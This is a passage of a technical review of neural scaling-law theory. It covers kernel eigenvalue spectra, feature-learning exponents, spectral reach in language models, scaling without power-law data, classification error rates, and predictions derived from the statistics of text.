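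A Gaussian kernel of width σ has c_ℓ proportional to σ^(-2ℓ), so each extra factor of coordinate j in a polynomial multiplies its eigenvalue by γ_j/σ². If γ_j/σ² = 0.1 j^(-1.5), the eigenvalue of the product of the first two raw coordinates falls between those of the ninth and tenth coordinates, so the model learns this product before most of the linear terms.

Karkada and colleagues prove that the approximation becomes exact for Gaussian data in the limit of a very wide Gaussian kernel, and in the limit of a dot-product kernel whose coefficients c_ℓ fall very quickly.

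To predict a learning curve, they also need the target's coefficients. They evaluate 30,000 Hermite polynomials on 80,000 labeled samples and project the labels onto the polynomials. Real images are not exactly Gaussian, so the polynomials are not orthogonal on them, and a direct projection would count some of the signal twice. They correct for this by orthogonalizing the polynomials one at a time, starting with the lowest degrees. The resulting coefficients do not depend on the kernel, so the same set works for many kernels. They then compute the learning curve with the standard loss formula for kernel ridge regression.

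The method's predicted curves closely followed the measured ones in tests on SVHN, ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, and CIFAR-5m, a set of more than five million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10. The targets included single polynomials and real distinctions such as vehicles versus animals or even versus odd digits. For polynomial targets, the method also predicted how many samples were needed to bring the error below 0.5, including the constant factor.

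In one comparison, Karkada and colleagues instead computed the eigenvalues from a kernel matrix for 25,000 images. Predictions based on these eigenvalues became less accurate as the number of training samples approached 25,000, which is the finite-sample problem described in the previous section. The Hermite method avoids this problem because it doesn't use a kernel matrix.

The predicted order of the eigenvalues no longer holds if the kernel is too narrow compared with the spread of the data, because high-degree terms are then no longer small. Because Laplace and ReLU kernels have a cusp, the approximation is reliable for them only if the inputs also have similar lengths, which happens when many raw directions have substantial variance. Karkada and colleagues measure this by the effective dimension (Σ γ_j)²/Σ γ_j² and find that about 20 is usually enough. Unprocessed CIFAR-5m images have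 an effective dimension of only about 9.

For these kernels they therefore partly equalized the variances and rescaled the images to the same length. This preprocessing also changes the spectrum, so the successful tests of the neural tangent kernel do not apply directly to unprocessed images. Even with this preprocessing, the coefficients c_ℓ of a kernel with a cusp eventually grow so fast that the series has to stop at a degree between about 5 and 10, so the method cannot describe the far tail, where the cusp determines α.

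The method also requires the data to be close enough to Gaussian. Its predictions were most accurate on CIFAR-10 and grew worse on SVHN, then MNIST, then a table of mushroom characteristics. MNIST has the most measurements of α and β, but its spectra are among those the method predicts least well.

### How much of β these theories explain

Most of this work derives α but assumes or measures β. Karkada and colleagues measure the target's coefficients from labels. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) prescribes power-law coefficients and solves for target weights that produce them. Rizzi and colleagues also assume a power law for the target in their main results.

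They do derive β for one class of targets, functions of a single weighted sum of the raw coordinates. If the squared weights fall as j^(-g) and α₀ > 1, then

β = α₀ + g,

up to logarithmic factors. The derivation assumes that Hermite polynomials can stand in for the true eigenfunctions, which numerical tests support. Equal weights (g = 0) give β = α, as a jump does in the geometric theory. The running example would need g = 0.5.

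The theory doesn't determine g for a real task, so this formula mostly restates the problem. On CIFAR-10 with random ReLU features, β is 1.10 and α is 1.33, so g would have to be about −0.23. The labels would then put more weight on low-variance directions, which is plausible if recognizing an object depends on fine detail. Nobody has tested this explanation.

The input spectrum alone does not determine how easily a function can be learned. In an example from Wortsman and Loureiro, when α₀ is below 1, raising it makes a quadratic function of the strongest raw coordinate easier to learn, but not the same function of the weakest coordinate.

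The geometric theory derives β from the target's smoothness and the dimension d. The relevant dimension can be smaller than that of the whole image. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) shows that infinitely wide convolutional networks can avoid the curse of dimensionality when the target depends on small regions of the input. This may be one reason Bordelon and Pehlevan found a steeper signal tail for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

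### Word frequencies

Word frequencies in text follow Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/i. In a linear model that predicts the next word from the current one, with one feature for each word in the vocabulary, this produces a power-law spectrum with α about 1. Only one feature is nonzero at a time, so the eigenvalues are the word frequencies, apart from a small correction for subtracting the mean. Kunstner and Bach (2025), cited by Wortsman and Loureiro, study scaling laws for linear models of this type.

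Word frequencies alone do not determine the spectrum for the much longer contexts that language models use. Rizzi and colleagues note that correlations between pairs of tokens in text also approximately follow a power law, but their theorems require Gaussian inputs and do not derive a value of α for text from those correlations.

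## Whether the assumptions describe trained neural networks

Every law so far assumes that training does not change the features. For a neural network, this holds only in the lazy regime, and most practical networks do not stay in that regime. Bordelon and colleagues point to experiments in which networks outside the lazy regime trained faster than lazy ones and had larger compute exponents than the fixed-feature theory predicts. They built a solvable model to find out when changing features can improve an exponent.

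### A solvable model of feature learning

The model's prediction is

ŷ = (1/p) a · Bx,

where x contains the features of the infinitely wide network's initial kernel, B is a matrix with p rows and a holds the output weights. In the random feature model B is random and training changes only a. Here gradient descent also changes B, at a relative speed γ. Setting γ to zero recovers fixed features.

Bordelon and colleagues restrict the updates of B to the p combinations of features present at the start, so training can strengthen or weaken these combinations but can't add new ones. Without this restriction, one of B's rows could come to match the target, and even a model with a single feature could fit any target.

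The new time exponent follows from a short argument. Suppose the loss falls as t^(-χ) with χ below 1. In this model the kernel then grows as t^(1−χ), which speeds up learning along every direction. After t steps, training has made as much progress as about t^(2−χ) steps with fixed features. Putting this into the time law, with ζ = (β−1)/α as before, gives a loss of t^(-ζ(2−χ)). The two expressions agree when χ = ζ(2−χ), so

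χ = 2ζ/(1+ζ) = 2(β−1)/(α+β−1).

This applies to hard targets (β < 1 + α). In the running example, the exponent rises from 2/3 to 4/5, so a tenfold reduction in loss takes 18 times as many steps instead of 32. When β is close to 1, the exponent nearly doubles.

Fitting a hard target requires weights of unlimited length, and the kernel grows with them because a and B grow together. In the running example, the weights that fit the first k directions have length proportional to k^(1/4). The boundary moves as t^0.8, so this length grows as t^0.2, and the kernel grows at the same rate. For an easy target (β > 1 + α), the weights have finite length, so the kernel stops growing. The exponent stays at (β−1)/α, and feature learning lowers the loss only by a constant factor.

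The effect of weak feature learning may take a long time to appear. The faster law takes over after about γ^(-1/(1−χ)) steps, ignoring constants. In the running example, that is 32 steps for γ = 0.5 but 100,000 for γ = 0.1.

The exponent for model size doesn't change, because the model still has only its original p combinations. The best use of compute does change, because model size must now be balanced against the new time law. The table compares fixed features (first number) with learned ones (second) for the running example and for the MNIST exponents of Velikanov and Yarotsky, α = 1.37 and β = 1.34.

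| Exponent | Fixed features | Learned features | Running example | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary, in time | 1/α | 2/(α+β−1) | 0.67, 0.80 | 0.73, 1.17 |
| Loss, in time | (β−1)/α | 2(β−1)/(α+β−1) | 0.67, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.40 |
| Loss, in compute | (β−1)/(1+α) | 2(β−1)/(α+β+1) | 0.40, 0.44 | 0.14, 0.18 |
| Best model size, in compute | 1/(1+α) | 2/(α+β+1) | 0.40, 0.44 | 0.42, 0.54 |

Feature learning also removes a conflict between the theory and language models. With fixed features, the ratio of the size exponent to the time exponent had to exceed 1, which ruled out the Besiroglu estimates. With learned features, the ratio is (α+β−1)/2, which can take any value above 1/2. Both published estimates fall in this range, but the wider range makes the ratio a weaker test of the theory.

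### Tests on deep networks

In the cleanest test, Bordelon and colleagues trained four-layer networks, 512 units wide, on functions of an angle, which makes the eigenfunctions of the initial kernel sine and cosine waves and lets the experimenters choose both exponents. A ReLU network has α = 2, and a target whose k-th wave has amplitude k^(-q) has β = 2q. In one series they varied the target so that ζ ran from 0.10 to 1.50, and in another they kept the target fixed and changed the activation function. The predicted exponents were accurate in both series. The exponent improved only for hard targets, as the model predicts.

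Results on images were less consistent. On a million synthetic digits resembling MNIST, a convolutional network had ζ = 0.30, and its loss followed the new exponent of 0.46. On CIFAR-5M, ζ was 0.075, and the loss followed the predicted exponent of 0.14 at first but then fell faster. Bordelon and colleagues conclude that nonlinear networks can show additional effects after enough training. They suggest extending the model to let it learn features outside the span of its initial ones, or changing how B evolves.

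Their theory also predicts that, because χ rises with ζ, an architecture that learns faster than another in the lazy regime will also learn faster when both learn features. If this holds, developers could use kernels for a quick first comparison of architectures, but Bordelon and colleagues say the prediction needs much more testing. The theory covers squared error and SGD, not the cross-entropy and Adam that developers use for most language models.

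### What the initial spectrum leaves out

In the circle and digit experiments, a spectrum measured before training can be used to predict the exponents of a network that changes its features. The old formula fails there, but a new formula using the same two initial exponents works. This partly answers the common objection that such predictions are impossible. The new formula works less well on CIFAR-5M, the more realistic of the two image tasks.

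A related objection is that the spectrum does not come from the data alone. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) argues that if correlations in the data were the only cause, different architectures trained on the same data would show similar power laws. Measurements of trained weight matrices do not show this similarity. In the paper's random-matrix model, heavy-tailed spectra arise from correlations in the data, low noise late in training, and structure that the architecture imposes on the eigenvectors.

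This counts against the idea that the raw data alone determine a network's spectrum. It is less of a problem for the regression theory, because that theory starts from the spectrum of a kernel, and the kernel already depends on the architecture. An exponent measured for one network may therefore not apply to another.

The link between spectrum and exponent can also break in a model that is still linear. *Superposition* means a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) reports that, without superposition, the loss of a linear student falls with exponent (a+2b−1)/a, where a and b describe the data and the target. This has the form of the ordinary time law with α = a and β = a + 2b. With superposition, the model learns the overlapping features collectively, and the exponent no longer follows the spectrum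 in this way. The random features in the regression theory also mix directions, so whether the law holds must depend on how the directions are mixed.

Some theories of feature learning predict the same ordering without assuming a fixed kernel. In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026), a network learns a feature only once the feature's signal-to-noise ratio passes a threshold, so it learns stronger features first. The paper conjectures that this threshold is higher for Adam than for the best possible method. If the two thresholds differ only by a constant factor, the scaling exponents are the same.

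### Which eigenvalues drive learning

Computing the full neural tangent kernel of a language model is usually too expensive, so few experiments have checked whether learning really moves from strong directions to weak ones. Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, found a cheap way to measure an average. For a small step of gradient descent, the loss falls at a rate set by the squared length of its gradient. They split this quantity into three factors:

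- the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the network's outputs;
- the trace of the current NTK, which measures how strongly the outputs respond to the parameters;
- the *spectral position*, Σ_k e_k² λ_k/Σ_j λ_j, where e_k² is the share of the output gradient along eigenvector k.

The spectral position lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when more of the remaining error lies along strong directions rather than weak ones. Gradients for individual samples give the first two factors and the total. Dividing the total by the two factors gives the spectral position, so there is no need to compute the kernel. The measurement less than doubles the compute needed for training. In random feature models with power-law data, the measured values at the start of training matched the theory.

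Nikolaou and colleagues then trained Llama 2 models of several sizes, in a single pass, on short synthetic stories and on predicting the next pixel of CIFAR-5M images. The spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training, leveling off in smaller models but continuing to fall in larger ones. They call the capacity to learn from weak directions *spectral reach*, and suggest that it helps explain why larger models achieve lower losses. The spectral position also fell in vision transformers trained to classify CIFAR-5M images. Larger models still reached lower positions under a parameterization that keeps the strength of feature learning equal across widths.

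Feature learning seems to help. When Nikolaou and colleagues trained only the last layer, the spectral position ended lower with frozen layers from a trained model than with random ones, for every model size and both datasets. During full training, the trace of the NTK grew, which offset about one order of magnitude of the decline in spectral position. With random frozen layers, the trace stayed constant. Bordelon and colleagues' model predicts a growing kernel for hard targets, but nobody has checked whether the growth rates agree.

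These findings are consistent with directions being learned in order, but the decline in spectral position is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it largely follows from the fact that learning slows down. With squared error and plain gradient descent, the spectral position times the trace is proportional to the rate at which the loss falls, divided by the loss. If the loss follows any power law in t and the trace is constant, the spectral position must therefore fall as 1/t. In the running example, it falls from 0.26 to about 0.0003 after 1,000 steps. The decline does show that a shrinking trace does not cause the slowdown.

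Another complication with text is that the next word is partly unpredictable, so some error stays in the output gradient however well the model has learned. As the learnable error shrinks, the spectral position falls even if little of the remaining error is learnable.

The plateau in small models is harder to reconcile with fixed features. A small random feature model eventually stops learning with some error left, and its gradient goes to zero. Its spectral position should then also go to zero, and sooner than in a large model. Optimizer noise could produce a plateau by keeping the gradients of small models from vanishing, but the plateau would then reflect noise as much as limited reach.

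An average also can't show the order in which a network learns individual directions, especially while those directions are changing. Nikolaou and colleagues sometimes saw sudden drops, which they interpret as moments when the network reorganizes its features. They propose measuring the spectral position on inputs that isolate one direction at a time, but constructing such inputs without the full kernel is an open problem. They also say establishing the mechanism would require experiments that directly alter the spectrum or the spectral position.

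### Scaling laws without power-law data

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) ask whether neural scaling laws require a power law in the data. They built a random graph of 8,192 nodes by joining each pair with the same small probability, which gave about 53,000 edges. They then trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next node in random walks on this graph. The walks visit the nodes with similar frequencies, and neither the graph's eigenvalues nor the walks follow a power law.

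The loss still followed a power law even though the graph's node frequencies did not. It fell with an average exponent of 1.03 in model size and 0.75 in the amount of data. The squared errors of these fits were about 7 and 24 times smaller, respectively, than those of the best exponential curves. A graph whose node frequencies do follow a power law gave similar results.

Barkeshli and colleagues also trained transformers on increasingly complex data, starting with simple data and ending with natural language. All the runs in the table used two-layer transformers and the same training method.

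| Training data | Exponent in model size | Exponent in data |
|---|---|---|
| Walks on the random graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text generated from word-pair frequencies | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| English web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The exponent for model size falls by half as the data become more complex, while the data exponent changes much less once the data come from language. The exponents also depend on the training method. With a more conventional parameterization, a longer context and larger batches, the exponents for English text were 0.35 and 0.51.

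The result refutes the claim that every neural scaling law comes from a power law in the data. The regression theory doesn't depend on that claim, because it shows only that power-law spectra are sufficient. In the same theory, fitting noisy labels gives an excess loss of about σ²p/n when n is well above p, which is a power law that requires no special spectrum. Barkeshli and colleagues derive the same 1/n law for learning a random walk by counting how often each step occurs, which is the simplest method. These calculations would make a data exponent near 1 unsurprising, but they don't explain the measured 0.75, which means the loss falls more slowly than it would with counting.

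They also suggest that power laws could develop in the network's internal activations during training and then produce the scaling law, even if the data have none. Measuring the activation or NTK spectrum of the random-walk models would test this possible reply. If those spectra are not power laws either, the regression models do not apply to these networks. The random-graph results depended on a careful search over learning rates, whereas the natural-language results were less sensitive to the learning rate.

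### Classification errors

*Error Rates for Kernel Classification under Source and Capacity Conditions* (Cui, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) calculates how fast a classifier's error rate falls, which the laws for squared error do not give. Each label is +1 or −1, the sign of a hidden function f*. The paper keeps the Gaussian features and the two power laws, with β now describing f*.

Ridge classification fits the labels with squared error and predicts the sign of the result. With the best penalty, the share of wrong predictions on a hard target falls as

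n^(-(β−1)/(2β)).

This is half the exponent for regression with noisy labels. For Gaussian features, the sign of f* equals a multiple of f* plus a remainder uncorrelated with the features. This remainder acts as label noise, even though the labels contain no errors. The error rate is proportional to the angle between the fitted function and f*. When the angle is small, it is proportional to the square root of the relative squared error, which halves the exponent.

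A support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, does better. Its error rate on a hard target falls as

n^(-(β−1)/(β+1)).

In the running example, the exponents are 1/4 for ridge classification and 1/3 for the support vector machine, compared with 1 for the squared error of an exact regression fit. Halving the error rate therefore takes 16 times as much data with ridge classification and 8 times as much with the support vector machine. For easy targets, the support vector machine's exponent stays at α/(α+2) however smooth f* is. At α = 1.5, the exponent is 0.43, better than the 0.33 guaranteed by older worst-case bounds.

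Cui and colleagues found that their predictions agreed well with simulations and with some real datasets. So changing the loss changes the formulas, but α and β can still determine the exponents. Earlier estimates of β don't carry over directly, because researchers usually fitted them to the ±1 labels rather than to a hidden function behind the labels. The results also don't directly cover cross-entropy.

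### Loss and capabilities

Another objection is that the scaling laws, even if correct, don't explain what makes large models useful. In the Gaussian theory, two datasets with the same eigenvalues, signal powers and noise have the same predicted loss curve. One could be English text and the other random numbers generated to match those quantities. A model trained on the random numbers would follow the predicted curve but learn nothing resembling language. Random features are enough to produce the laws, so a power-law loss curve is not evidence that a network has learned good representations.

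The objection is correct about what the theory covers, because regression predicts an average error and an ability such as arithmetic may affect only a tiny part of that average. But the relevant covariance is that of the features, so the claim that only the covariance of the data matters is slightly too strong. For a quadratic kernel, the features are products of raw inputs, so their covariance includes averages of products of four inputs. The signal powers also depend on how the labels relate to all these features. The theory can therefore account for a good deal of higher-order structure, although it reduces that structure to two lists of numbers.

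Smooth loss curves are compatible with abrupt changes in ability. Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that some abilities of language models appear suddenly as the models grow, and Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that part of the effect comes from how researchers score the tests. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) shows how a smooth curve could contain real jumps. When training starts from very small weights, the model learns each feature in a sudden step. If the growth rates and contributions of the features follow power laws, the many small steps add up to a power law in the loss. The exponent then describes how fast the loss falls overall, but not which step brings a particular ability.

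The regression theory also treats training samples as interchangeable random draws. Sorscher and colleagues showed in 2022 that choosing examples carefully can make the loss fall faster than a power law, so the exponents depend on how the data are collected as well as on the data themselves.

### Pattern frequencies instead of eigenvalues

Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks learn discrete skills, or quanta, whose frequencies follow a power law. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into laws for model size, data and training time. It assumes that a task consists of independent patterns, and that pattern k occurs with frequency f_k ∝ k^(-ν), where ν > 1. The loss above its minimum is the total frequency of the patterns not yet learned, so after the model has learned the first k patterns, this excess loss is proportional to k^(-(ν−1)).

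Each resource moves this frontier differently:

- **Model size.** Zou and colleagues assume that a model with p parameters can store about p^ω patterns, with ω at most 1.
- **Data.** A model can't learn a pattern that it has never seen. Among n samples, pattern k is missing with probability (1−f_k)^n, so the frontier lies near n^(1/ν). Requiring ten examples instead of one changes only the constant.
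- **Training time.** The remaining error on pattern k shrinks as exp(−c t f_k^ρ), so the frontier moves as t^(1/(νρ)). An analysis of deep linear networks gives ρ ≥ 2, because rare patterns receive fewer updates and each update also corrects less of the error.

The table compares the resulting loss exponents with those of regression on a hard target.

| Resource | Regression with Gaussian features | Pattern frequencies |
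|---|---|---|
| Model size | β−1 | ω(ν−1) |
| Samples, noiseless labels | β−1 | (ν−1)/ν |
| Samples, noisy labels, best penalty | (β−1)/β | – |
| Training time | (β−1)/α | (ν−1)/(νρ) |

Both theories have an ordered list and a boundary that moves along it, and in both the loss is roughly equal to what lies beyond the boundary. Their time laws are the same when β = ν and α = νρ. The main difference is that a pattern's frequency determines both its importance and how fast it is learned, whereas in regression, signal and variance can vary separately.

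Zou and colleagues tested their laws on a synthetic task with 1,000 tokens. At ν = 1.5 the frontier moved with the amount of data as predicted, and its movement during training gave ρ ≈ 2.03. The capacity frontier grew as p^0.53, an exponent they measured but did not predict. They have not tested the theory on natural data.

The shape of the boundary would not distinguish the theories. Zou and colleagues define the frontier as a sharp boundary whose relative width shrinks to zero. But their formula for missing patterns gives a gradual transition at every n, though the exponents don't depend on its width. At ν = 1.5, the pattern with a 90 percent chance of being missing has a rank about 8 times that of the pattern with a 10 percent chance.

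The number of samples gives a better test. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (Sous and Winer, 2026) studies a linear model in which feature j is nonzero with probability j^(-ν) and is scaled to have variance j^(-α). The target weights have equal variance. If ν is at most 1, the scaling exponents for model size and data are both α − 1, as with Gaussian features. If ν is above 1, only about the first n^(1/ν) features appear in n samples, as in Yan and colleagues' model. The size exponent remains α − 1, but the data exponent drops to (α − 1)/ν. For α = 2 and ν = 1.5, the size exponent is 1 and the data exponent is about 0.67. A nonlinear two-layer network showed the same asymmetry in experiments.

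This suggests an experiment that keeps the covariance fixed while changing how often each feature appears. The data exponent should stay the same if it depends only on the eigenvalues, but fall as features become rarer if it depends on coverage. The experiment requires noiseless labels and full training, because label noise alone lowers the regression exponent to (β−1)/β, which has the same form as the frequency result, and a single pass can hide the effect of rare features. For the same reasons, the published fits to language models can't distinguish between these explanations.

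A second experiment would remove every example of one rare pattern from the training set. A frequency theory with independent patterns predicts no improvement on that pattern, however much other data the model is trained on. With Gaussian features, the model could still improve somewhat on it by learning from the other samples.

Word frequencies can also lead to a scaling law through entropy. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from Zipf's law and derives a power law for the growth of vocabulary with text length. It then assumes that the entropy of long blocks of text grows in the same way, which leads to scaling laws in data, parameters and compute. Why the entropy of real language should grow this way remains an open question.

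### Predicting exponents from the statistics of text

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponent of a real language model from separate measurements of two properties of its text. The first is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls toward its limit as the number of previous tokens, m, grows. It falls as m^(-u). The second is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance m between them, as m^(-v). No one has yet made such a prediction from kernel spectra or pattern frequencies.

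A dataset of n tokens has sampling noise of about 1/√n, so a model can detect correlations only up to a distance of about n^(1/(2v)). More data lengthen the context that the model can use, and the loss above its limit falls as

n^(-u/(2v)).

The formula, which has no free parameters, closely matched the losses of GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models trained from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple generated stories, and on Wikipedia articles. It also predicted how to rescale the loss curves for different context lengths so that they fall on a single curve.

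The two measurements partly depend on training. Cagnetta and colleagues can't compute u from word counts because most long contexts occur only once, so they estimate it from the losses of their best-trained models at different context lengths. This gave 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for Wikipedia. The estimates hardly differed between architectures and were made without using the slope of the loss against n. The theory covers only the amount of data, and the tests used small datasets.

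Cagnetta and colleagues argue that fixed-feature theories offer little guidance for language models, because these models learn grammatical and semantic features during training. Their own formula assumes that a model quickly learns everything within the usable context. They expect kernel methods not to do this, because the number of possible contexts grows so fast. Training a kernel method and a transformer on the same text would test the argument. If the kernel method's loss falls clearly more slowly than n^(-u/(2v)) while the transformer's loss falls at that rate, feature learning changes the data exponent as well as the time exponent.
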